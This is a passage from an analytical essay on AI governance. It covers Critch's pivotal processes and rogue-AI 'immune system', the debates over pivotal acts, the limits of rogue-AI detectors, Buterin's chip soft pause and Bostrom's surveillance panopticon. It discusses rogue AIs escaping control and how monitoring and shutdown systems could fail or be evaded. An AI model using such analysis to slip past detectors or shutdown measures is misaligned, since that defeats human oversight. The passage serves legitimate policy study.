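He expects the hostility to spread inside the company too. As the team grows, its members no longer all know one another, and an "us against the world" attitude is hard to keep up when people keep joining and leaving. A new employee who questions the plan may look like a potential traitor. The chief executive also has reason to worry that employees who are ready to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day decide that the greater good requires taking the AGI for themselves.

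If the team acquires a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down. Critch thinks this pressure would make rash decisions hard to prevent. Competitors will probably learn of the plan from former employees, if not sooner. They will then fear for their property, and perhaps for their lives, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They will also have a new reason to build AGI first, because whoever comes second may lose everything. A plan meant to end a dangerous race therefore makes it faster and more desperate in the meantime.

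These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company where all this happened. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, but that also meant nobody had been able to observe its effects on a leading company. The prediction about racing seems the most solid, because it requires only that rivals believe the threat.

One reader objected that a company's attitude before it has an aligned AGI hardly matters, because it can then ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk it out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. This might be true of the final decision. But rivals would become afraid years earlier, when there was no AGI to consult, and they would have little reason to trust advice from a competitor's AGI.

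### From emergency tools to an AI immune system

Critch is open to destroying hardware. He supports what he calls Idea A, for "alright", which is that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He rejects Idea B, for "bad", which is that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these tools. He prefers tools aimed at hardware to explosives or brainwashing campaigns because they do less damage to everything else.

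In his second essay, Critch turns Idea A into an example of what he calls a pivotal outcome, a state of affairs that puts humanity on a safer path. In this "AI immune system", the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of non-nuclear emitters also physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents, meaning AIs that act outside human control. The emitters use electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can disable electronics.

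Critch would call this system a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each contributed a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. He thinks the process is safer because it can go step by step instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is more practical, since nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains or alarm everyone else by planning to act alone. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it. He admits that the immune system needs many more details and improvements to be adequate, but asks readers to ignore this so that he can discuss who should build it.

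### Yudkowsky's reply

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software to make it impossible to break into. He asked Critch to say more about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and how it would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence it would inflict on countries that refused monitoring, and whether, to limit civilian deaths, AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. Finally, he asked who would control the drones and whether people could be sure that the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

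Yudkowsky explained that he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. He argued that a plan sounds less scary when its author is vague about what it involves and how it comes about, and he referred Critch to George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language". He said nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it less vague.

Some of this is unfair. Yudkowsky added the drones, and fifty governments that each run emitters on their own soil are not a world dictatorship. But his questions about monitoring and refusal apply to the finished system whether one institution builds it or fifty do, and Critch had set aside the part of his example that most needed defending.

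Another participant argued more generally that a typical pivotal act leaves nobody else with the hardware to build an AGI, and that it is clear how this keeps the world safe. It is much less clear that a process involving many parties could produce anything equally safe. A second participant replied that such a process might end with nobody building autonomous AGI, or with nobody building it until researchers have solved alignment. Those outcomes would be safe, but somebody would have to check that everyone was complying.

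### What sharing control changes

The immune system seems to forbid little. People may keep their chips and use them for almost anything, including building AI, as long as the AI doesn't go rogue. But the operators can't know which machines are running a rogue AI unless they can observe every machine that might be. Sharing the work among many institutions doesn't reduce the number of machines to observe. And because software can move between countries, a single country outside the system could shelter a rogue AI from all the others.

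Sharing the system among many institutions makes more difference to how a shutdown is carried out. A government can use its own police and courts to switch off a data centre on its own territory, without attacking anyone. This removes much of the violence that Yudkowsky asked about, but only for countries that take part. One commenter asked what a system in the United States would do if it believed that a rogue AI was in China or Russia. Its operators could leave the AI running, put pressure on the other government, or fire across the border. Sharing also doesn't make the monitoring less intrusive. The monitoring is more intrusive than counting chips, because the operators have to find out what the machines are doing.

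Critch doesn't say when the shutdown system should end, and sharing control among institutions doesn't settle that. The system has to run for as long as somebody could release a rogue AI. Having many members may make it harder to keep the system going, since any of them can leave early, and also harder to wind it down, since no single member can end it for everyone.

The power of each participant shrinks the most. No single government could use the emitters to rule the world, which makes the plan much easier for states to accept. The protection is weaker inside each country. A government that can monitor and disable any computer in its territory could easily use this power against journalists or the opposition, and such function creep might begin with any of the fifty operators.

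*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a similar arrangement among the owners of aligned AGIs. If there are only a few of them and they have similar values, they might carry out a pivotal act together. But to stop AGI from spreading further, this loose coalition might still surveil everyone. The essay mentions a proposal to protect privacy through encryption, but leaves open whether it is possible. Critch's proposal therefore addresses much of the worry about who is in control, but leaves most of the surveillance in place.

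### Detecting a rogue AI

Commenters debated at length whether anyone could build a reliable detector. One, who had spent a career working on hardware and software systems, argued that engineers can make some computers extremely hard to break into by keeping them simple and isolated. A detector can't be fully isolated, because it has to examine what suspicious machines send out, but careful design would limit the damage if someone tampered with it. The detector could also fail without tampering, by not recognising a rogue AI.

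This participant was not convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite kind of behaviour, and the other person in the exchange agreed. A program that breaks into computers might be a rogue AI, but it might also belong to criminals, an intelligence agency, or researchers testing security.

The other person then set out four possibilities, all of them unattractive:

- If the detector is imprecise and quick to fire, it shuts down practically every computer.
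- If it is imprecise and slow to fire, a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
- If it is precise but nobody ever updates it, its designers must have got a very difficult task right once and for all, without testing it on newer AIs.
- If it is precise because its designers constantly update it, everyone who works on the updates becomes a target, and the designers have to protect the whole process against continual attack.

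If AI keeps changing, the only realistic candidate is a precise detector with constant updates, which is a case of required growth. Whoever writes the updates decides, month by month, what counts as a rogue AI worldwide. The detector may fall behind if every participating country has to approve each update, but having one trusted body write them for everyone would again centralize much of the control that Critch wanted to share.

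Even a very precise detector would raise many false alarms, because rogue AIs would be rare and computers are common. Suppose that the system watches a billion machines, that it produces one false alarm per million machines a year, and that it catches all ten rogue AIs that appear in a year. It then produces 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. The chance that any particular alarm is real is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If the emitters fire automatically, they wrongly shut down about 1,000 machines a year, and a pulse would probably damage other equipment nearby. More precise detectors do better:

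| False alarms per machine per year | Wrongful shutdowns a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 91% |

All these figures are invented, but they show how hard the system would be to design. A thousand wrongful shutdowns a year might be tolerable if each were a brief loss of power and the alternative were extinction. They would be harder to accept if the machines controlled hospitals or power stations. The participant with the engineering background suspected that the pulse emitters would be, in effect, missiles with a special warhead, which would make every false alarm much more serious.

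That participant proposed that people should review each alarm before anyone acts on it. In the example, they could easily manage the load of fewer than three alarms a day. If they cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed nine of the ten real ones, the system would make ten wrongful shutdowns a year and nine correct ones. But a rogue AI might copy itself elsewhere during the review. The reviewers would also need to look closely at what somebody's computer had been doing, so making the system more accurate would make it more intrusive.

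Watching fewer machines also reduces false alarms. If a rogue AI could run only in one of 10,000 large data centres, and the detector raised one false alarm a year per million sites, there would be one false alarm a century on average. This chokepoint lasts only as long as dangerous AIs need large data centres.

Reviewers may also disagree about what has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants played senior American officials who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they considered it very important to identify the attacker quickly. If many governments shared a shutdown system, each would have to identify the attacker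 itself or trust another government's judgement. A government that didn't accept that an AI was to blame might see a pulse on its territory as an act of war.

A second RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AIs that hunt the rogue one. Vermeer judges none of them reliable. The pulses might fail against shielded equipment, yet wreck the electricity supply and provoke a nuclear war.

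Critch's emitters would be local and non-nuclear, so this does not directly test his proposal, although shielding could be a problem for them too. On the larger question, Vermeer gives Critch some support, concluding that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis so that they can respond quickly at the local and national levels instead of taking one drastic global action. He also concludes that preventing such a crisis is most important. A shutdown system that acts only after an AI has gone rogue may act too late, and its operators would then want the power to stop dangerous projects earlier.

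### Keeping pivotal acts on the table

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to Critch's suggestion that people avoid advocating pivotal acts. He wanted researchers to search for acts that are less destructive than melting GPUs and for which an AI would be easier to align. He thought humanity should obviously choose a process if the search showed that one was most likely to succeed. Until then, he saw no reason to narrow the options for a problem that was already extremely hard.

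Bensinger also had practical worries about processes. A plan with many steps and participants has more places to fail, and its complexity can hide the step that is supposed to save the world, which makes mistakes harder to find. Committees might also delay a good plan until it is too late. He expected that the world would have only a few years once somebody worked out how to build AGI, and that careful developers would already be slower than careless ones. Any unnecessary step could then cause the careful developers to fail, or tempt them to cut corners on safety.

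Critch had called a distributed process safer. Bensinger replied that a choice can be safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster, without making a disaster any less likely to happen. His example was the FDA, the American drug regulator, which banned some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the harm from bad tests, but he thinks the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a company that renounces pivotal acts won't cause a disaster by attempting one, but somebody else's AI may still destroy the world.

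He also argued that stigmatizing pivotal acts is unwise even for people who agree with Critch. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity needs a pivotal act. If stigma stops people from discussing and planning one, humanity will be unprepared if it does need one, and people may rush into a bad plan at the last minute. Bensinger put the chance that a pivotal process saves the future at about 2 to 5%, and one of his critics gave a similar figure for pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that both sides encourage serious discussion of the option they think unlikely.

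That would be a fair trade-off if discussion did no harm. But if Critch is right that rivals race faster when they hear of such plans, talking about them does harm even when nobody acts on them. How much harm probably depends on who is talking. Independent researchers who compare scenarios in public don't frighten anyone very much, whereas an AI company that does the same in private is doing what Critch warns against. He aimed his criticism mainly at companies, so the two positions are closer than their dispute suggests.

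Bensinger's critic thought the real disagreement was about continuity. People who expect change to come in jumps look for one decisive action, while those who expect gradual change look for many modest ones. The critic complained that the definition of a pivotal act automatically excludes modest actions, such as a programme with a good chance of getting another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year.

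If such a programme persuaded 20% of the remaining careless developers to become careful every year, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) would still be careless after ten years. That would be a great success if each careless developer added only a little to the risk. It might not be if a single one could destroy the world, and somebody would still have to stop those who remained.

The critic gave a second reason for the disagreement, which was that more optimistic people have much more to lose from a gamble than people who are nearly certain of disaster. Bensinger answered that he didn't see a pivotal act as a gamble, and compared it to a specific key that fits a lock. He also denied having any general belief in jumps. He argued that AGI is an invention, and that an invention starts working at some particular time, just as a washing machine can do things that a chariot can't. The critic was unpersuaded and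 suspected that Bensinger found some arguments convincing because of an underlying taste for sharp turns. Neither could settle the matter by looking at existing systems, because they were arguing about AIs that nobody had built.

### Lowering the risk step by step

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a fuller case for small steps in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. They can also use up the "free energy", such as unprotected computers and easy ways to make money, that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He argued that these contributions can greatly reduce the total risk even if none of them is decisive.

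A simple calculation shows how this could work. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of a catastrophe over all future years is only about 19%. No single year's work is pivotal in this example, but the safeguards have to stay in place and keep improving. The example also depends on the risk building up slowly enough for the improvements to matter, which wouldn't happen if AI went from harmless to overwhelming within a few weeks.

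Christiano expects more warning than that. He thinks AIs will get better at research gradually and will help with alignment well before any could easily defeat humanity. But he agrees with Yudkowsky on much else. He thinks the world could become unrecognisable within years, or even months, of AIs starting to have a large effect on it. He also thinks governments may respond badly even when the danger is clear, and COVID-19 made him less confident that humanity would rise to the challenge.

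He also criticises pivotal acts on political grounds. Like the critics who feared an "AGI-powered world government", he points out that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to achieve the same restrictions. That would be historically unusual, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. Using political influence would change who imposes the restrictions, but they would cover the same computers, and governments would have to inspect them.

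Christiano's gradual approach also needs careful AIs to withstand careless ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that good AIs would be enough, because attackers can have a large advantage even when defenders have better AIs. A defender who respects the law needs the consent of everyone whose computers, water supply or airports need protection, while an out-of-control AI acts without consent and may need only one weak point. If defence is that difficult, the gradual approach again depends on preventing careless people from building AGI.

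A more hopeful reader of Critch's first essay asked why a group with a safe AGI couldn't let other projects continue and make people harder to harm, for example by producing vaccines quickly or by threatening to shut down any AI that attacked. The group's lead in technology might also help it grow faster than its rivals. The reader later recognized that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one, because caution takes time and money.

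### Buterin's defensive programme

The most developed programme of this kind is d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, and choosing ones that don't give more power to a central authority. He considers ways an AI might take over the world and proposes a defence against each. Better computer security would protect against hacking, while cleaner air and faster vaccines would protect against an engineered plague. People could resist manipulation by using AI assistants that run on their own devices and act only in their interests.

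In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin replies to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He supposes that cleaner air reduces disease transmission fourfold, that quick tests reduce it threefold because infected people stay at home, and that stronger immune defences reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An attack might still be terrible, but he argues that a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

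Unlike Critch's immune system, an air filter works without anyone knowing who released the virus, so nobody has to watch laboratories or read messages. Buterin describes this approach as putting armour on the sheep rather than hunting down all the wolves. He also worries that a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and turn it against people. Critch's network of emitters would be one such system.

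If such defences worked completely, they would make most other controls unnecessary. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that stopping a superintelligence when it tries to do harm would protect people from AIs that obey a dictator or an ambitious company, as well as from AIs that escape control. Even openly available AI would no longer threaten humanity's existence. But Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and they hold only if the leading AI does not control all the authorities that run local defences, cannot hack those defences, and does not persuade people to stop defending themselves. Some of the defences also depend on AI nearly as capable as the attacker's.

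They would also take time to build. Critics told Buterin that if AGI was only three years away, speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, and the world would also have to slow down dangerous ones. He found this the most compelling objection to his programme, and it led him to consider two kinds of regulation. He would start with legal liability for people who use AI and for the companies that develop or provide it. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

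Buterin suggests building a secure component into every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and spare another's. They would also find it hard to exempt the armed forces, which Buterin regards as the most likely source of an AI disaster.

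This "soft pause" is much narrower than the AI immune system. The three bodies make one decision for all the chips, so nobody needs to detect rogue AIs on a billion machines. Consumer laptops stay outside the system, and most people wouldn't notice it until a pause. Inspectors would still need to check that chips contain the component and that nobody has removed it, though Buterin thinks these inspections could be random.

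Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop the world's industrial AI alone. This makes it very hard for one body to keep dangerous AI running, but quite easy for one body to cause an accidental shutdown or threaten a deliberate one. The three bodies would have to produce 156 signatures a year between them. If each signature had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being missed, there would be about a 14% chance each year that at least one was missing, unless the design included a grace period.

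A pause of one or two years is probably too short for algorithmic progress to undo. At the rate in the OpenAI analysis that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, better algorithms would take a little over four years to make up for a 90% cut in computing power and about eight and a half years to make up for a 99% cut. This might take less time if AIs do more of the research.

The ability to pause would also be lost, though more slowly. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and he calls both liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. That pressure would help keep the scheme limited while dangerous AI needs industrial chips. Once dangerous AI can run on laptops, the same pressure would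 keep the scheme from working, and people would have to rely on whatever defences they had built by then.

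## Bostrom's case for universal monitoring

Buterin's soft pause works only while dangerous AI needs industrial chips. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already considered dangers that need no special equipment. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what could protect civilisation if anyone could destroy a city with things found in most homes. He writes about technology in general, and most of his examples are nuclear or biological. He concludes that only a state able to watch everyone could reliably stop such attacks, though he does not say that governments should start monitoring everyone.

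### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

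Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions. Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that a battery, a metal object and some glass would have been enough to make one.

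In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the idea. Suppose he then persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside its own laboratories. Students who have lost their field speculate about the secret until some work it out, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The authorities might next try to remove the ingredients, but metal and glass are too common to eliminate, and people hide batteries. After bombs have destroyed several cities, the state executes people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials and uses paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring to find them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who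 can build a bomb.

Each measure in the story is wider because the previous one failed. Control begins with a handful of physicists, then extends to a whole science, to household objects, and finally to everyone. This is an almost pure case of required growth, since nobody in the story has to want power for its own sake.

### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three parts:

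- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

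Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What would mainly help |
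|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Monitoring people closely enough to stop them beforehand |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can attack without fear of retaliation | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A global authority that can disarm states and inspect them |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to emissions | Very many people each do a little damage | Rules that bind every state, with penalties after the fact |
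| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody knows about the risk | More caution before using a new technology |

Only type 1 clearly calls for watching everybody. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under type 2a, so on his own analysis it is a reason to control powerful developers, but not necessarily to monitor the whole population.

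Whether a technology creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expects that some group would destroy civilisation within a few years.

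### Why gentler remedies fall short

Bostrom doubts that anyone could stop technological development altogether, and thinks that doing so would itself be a catastrophe. He favours avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective technologies, but he expects this mostly to delay the danger.

Making people less destructive helps surprisingly little, because nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take one willing attacker or thousands. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the pool of such attackers, would cut the risk from type 1 technologies by perhaps 5 or 10%. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten in some range, halving the pool helps only when that number lies between the new total and the old one. That interval covers about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2), which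 is 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six.

The police would therefore have to stop almost everyone who tries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy and could not be deterred. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them tried once and the police stopped 99%, 80 attacks would succeed. Even if the police stopped 99.99%, there would be about a 55% chance of losing at least one city. That risk would be far too high if a single success could kill billions.

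Good policing in most countries isn't enough, because an attacker could work in a country that refuses to monitor its citizens. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy. He therefore adds global governance to policing. He notes that, for his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everyone else.

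### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could observe any inmate. In Bostrom's example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse the system.

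The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested or otherwise punished. Wearers may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

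Bostrom adds some protections. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and people monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation.

Bostrom calculates that if the monitoring system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, this comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was roughly 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates. It was below 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. More seriously, Bostrom gives no breakdown of the $140 and only says what would follow if costs fell that far.

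The number of officers needed would depend on how often the software raised an alarm. If it flagged each of 8 billion people once a month and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the reviews would take 16 billion hours a year, the work of about 9 million full-time officers. With one alarm per person per year, about 740,000 officers would be enough.

Bostrom expects that at $140 the system would pay for itself even without preventing a catastrophe, because the police could also use it to nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. That makes function creep part of the financial case for building it. The system would also let the authorities monitor digital activity without breaking encryption, since the cameras would show them everything people typed and read.

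### Bostrom's own reservations

Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He lists several possible downsides, but admits that his paper discusses almost none at length. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A captured world government might end political progress. In a 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, he counted a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow as an existential risk, alongside extinction.

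Readers often miss Bostrom's qualifications. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising his proposal, one reader objected that Bostrom had never presented his plan as a cure for everything. The essay's author conceded that some wording had been sloppy. But the policy journal that published Bostrom's paper printed it with a box of policy implications, according to which a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". An official who reads only the box could easily overlook the qualifications.

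The reservations are harder to act on because a panopticon would take years to build, while a blogger might explain a new way to cause mass destruction within days of its discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would create a "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of the system. A possible safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision.

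### A factory and a kitchen

How broad the control must be depends mainly on how cheap and ordinary the dangerous activity is. Suppose the aim is to prevent anyone from secretly building a nuclear weapon. If the essential material comes only from 100 large industrial plants worldwide, stationing ten resident inspectors at each would take 1,000 people. They would be looking for a few specific substances in places where most people never go.

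In one of Bostrom's variations, anyone can build the bomb at a kitchen sink in an afternoon. There might be 2 billion kitchens. If each inspector made 2,500 visits a year, it would take 800,000 inspectors to see every kitchen annually. Even then, a visit on a random day would have only about a 1 in 365 chance of falling on the day someone built the bomb. To stop most attempts, somebody or something would have to watch every day. Because the ingredients are harmless and common, the watchers would have to pay attention to what people do with their hands. The aim is the same as before, but it now requires something like the freedom tag instead of a thousand inspectors.

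One scarce ingredient is enough to prevent this. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) cites the weapons designer Ted Taylor's explanation that a crude nuclear bomb requires plutonium, high explosives and otherwise only things from a hardware store. Governments can therefore concentrate on the plutonium. But the scarcity may not last. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kiloton bomb would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so weapons are expensive because nobody knows an easy way to make them, not because energy is expensive.

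Dangerous biotechnology could stay in a few facilities that can be monitored, or become something people can do at home. To keep one dangerous step in such facilities, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should sell synthetic DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. For the same reason, he wants to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make enrichment plants smaller and harder for inspectors to find. Both proposals would protect ordinary people from surveillance by restricting scientists and engineers. Falling compute needs, a central problem for MIRI's draft treaty to halt superintelligence, would likewise move AI development from large facilities towards people's homes.

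### Is mass destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

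Past trends are weak evidence about a black ball, however, because a single discovery could break them. Nielsen points out that before physicists understood nuclear fission, the idea that bringing two small pieces of metal together could destroy a city would have sounded absurd. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even without new controls, and complains that many technologists assume this without arguing for it. Hanson's point still counts against building a panopticon now, because if nobody can show that the danger is growing, the panopticon's drawbacks are much more certain than its benefits.

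### Emergency powers that stay

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments answer a threat with emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they argue that its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war likewise gave the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Fear of extinction could justify even greater powers. They add that the organisations most likely to create such dangers, including powerful states and huge technology companies, often run the surveillance too.

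In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) explain why such powers might have no natural limit. They distinguish a threat, which causes harm fairly directly, from a risk, which only makes future harm possible. Governments that treat every risk as a security matter can always find another risk. Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what humanity's security requires, and fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

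Ćirković defends Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand the proposal, because its measures become more oppressive only in proportion to the danger. That answer works better for a known danger than for an unknown one. Bostrom says that a particular vulnerability can close once people have an affordable defence. But a system meant to catch any future black ball has no such end point, because another might appear as long as people keep inventing.

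A panopticon could also entrench the regime that runs it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI surveillance and lie detection among the developments that could help lock in a regime's values. A world government's constitution might last extremely long if AI enforced it and there were no rival states. The same tools might also expose bioterrorists or people plotting a coup, which could prevent a different tyranny.

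### Would the monitoring work?

Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This leaves Bostrom without a real example of policing nearly as reliable as his argument requires. It doesn't show that a panopticon would fail, though, because a panopticon would observe far more than any existing system.

Monitoring might even create attackers. Ćirković, an astronomer, names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy everything. More surveillance could then produce more such people, which would seem to call for still more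 surveillance.

A novel can't show how large this effect is. But if the police stop a fixed share of attempts, doubling the number of attackers doubles the number of successes. Resentment could therefore cancel much of the system's benefit, especially where even one success is too many.

### Looking for something less intrusive

Ćirković would rather tackle the problem earlier, by working against totalitarian movements and by mapping which technologies lead to which others. Researchers could then recognise black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which parts of a car tend to fail and so doesn't need to monitor them all. But a good map would also help attackers. Nielsen recounts that a physicist worked out the design of a simple bomb after Taylor's hints about it appeared in a book. Somebody would have to keep the map secret, and Bostrom's Szilard scenario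 shows how hard that is.

Cremer and Kemp ask why governments shouldn't simply ban dangerous technologies. Their example is a 1970s treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging for technologies that need a large state programme, but it is weaker evidence that a ban could stop something anyone could make at home, unless the ban came before anyone had discovered how to make it.

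Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept a panopticon, but doesn't want to dismiss surveillance altogether. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He is encouraged that Apple seems to have done relatively little harm, even though it knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Apple can't arrest anyone and a system for stopping attacks needs that power. Nielsen's guarantees could limit what officials learn and how they use it, but if the danger can come from any kitchen, the system still has to cover every kitchen. Critch's AI immune system similarly has to observe every machine that might run a rogue AI.

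## MIRI's draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Bostrom's case for monitoring every home applies only to dangers that people can produce at home. Training one of the most capable AIs still takes thousands of specialised chips, and MIRI wants governments to halt such training while that remains true. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement for a halt that could last for decades. The draft specifies who would inspect what, which most discussions of pivotal acts leave open.

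### From pivotal acts to a ban

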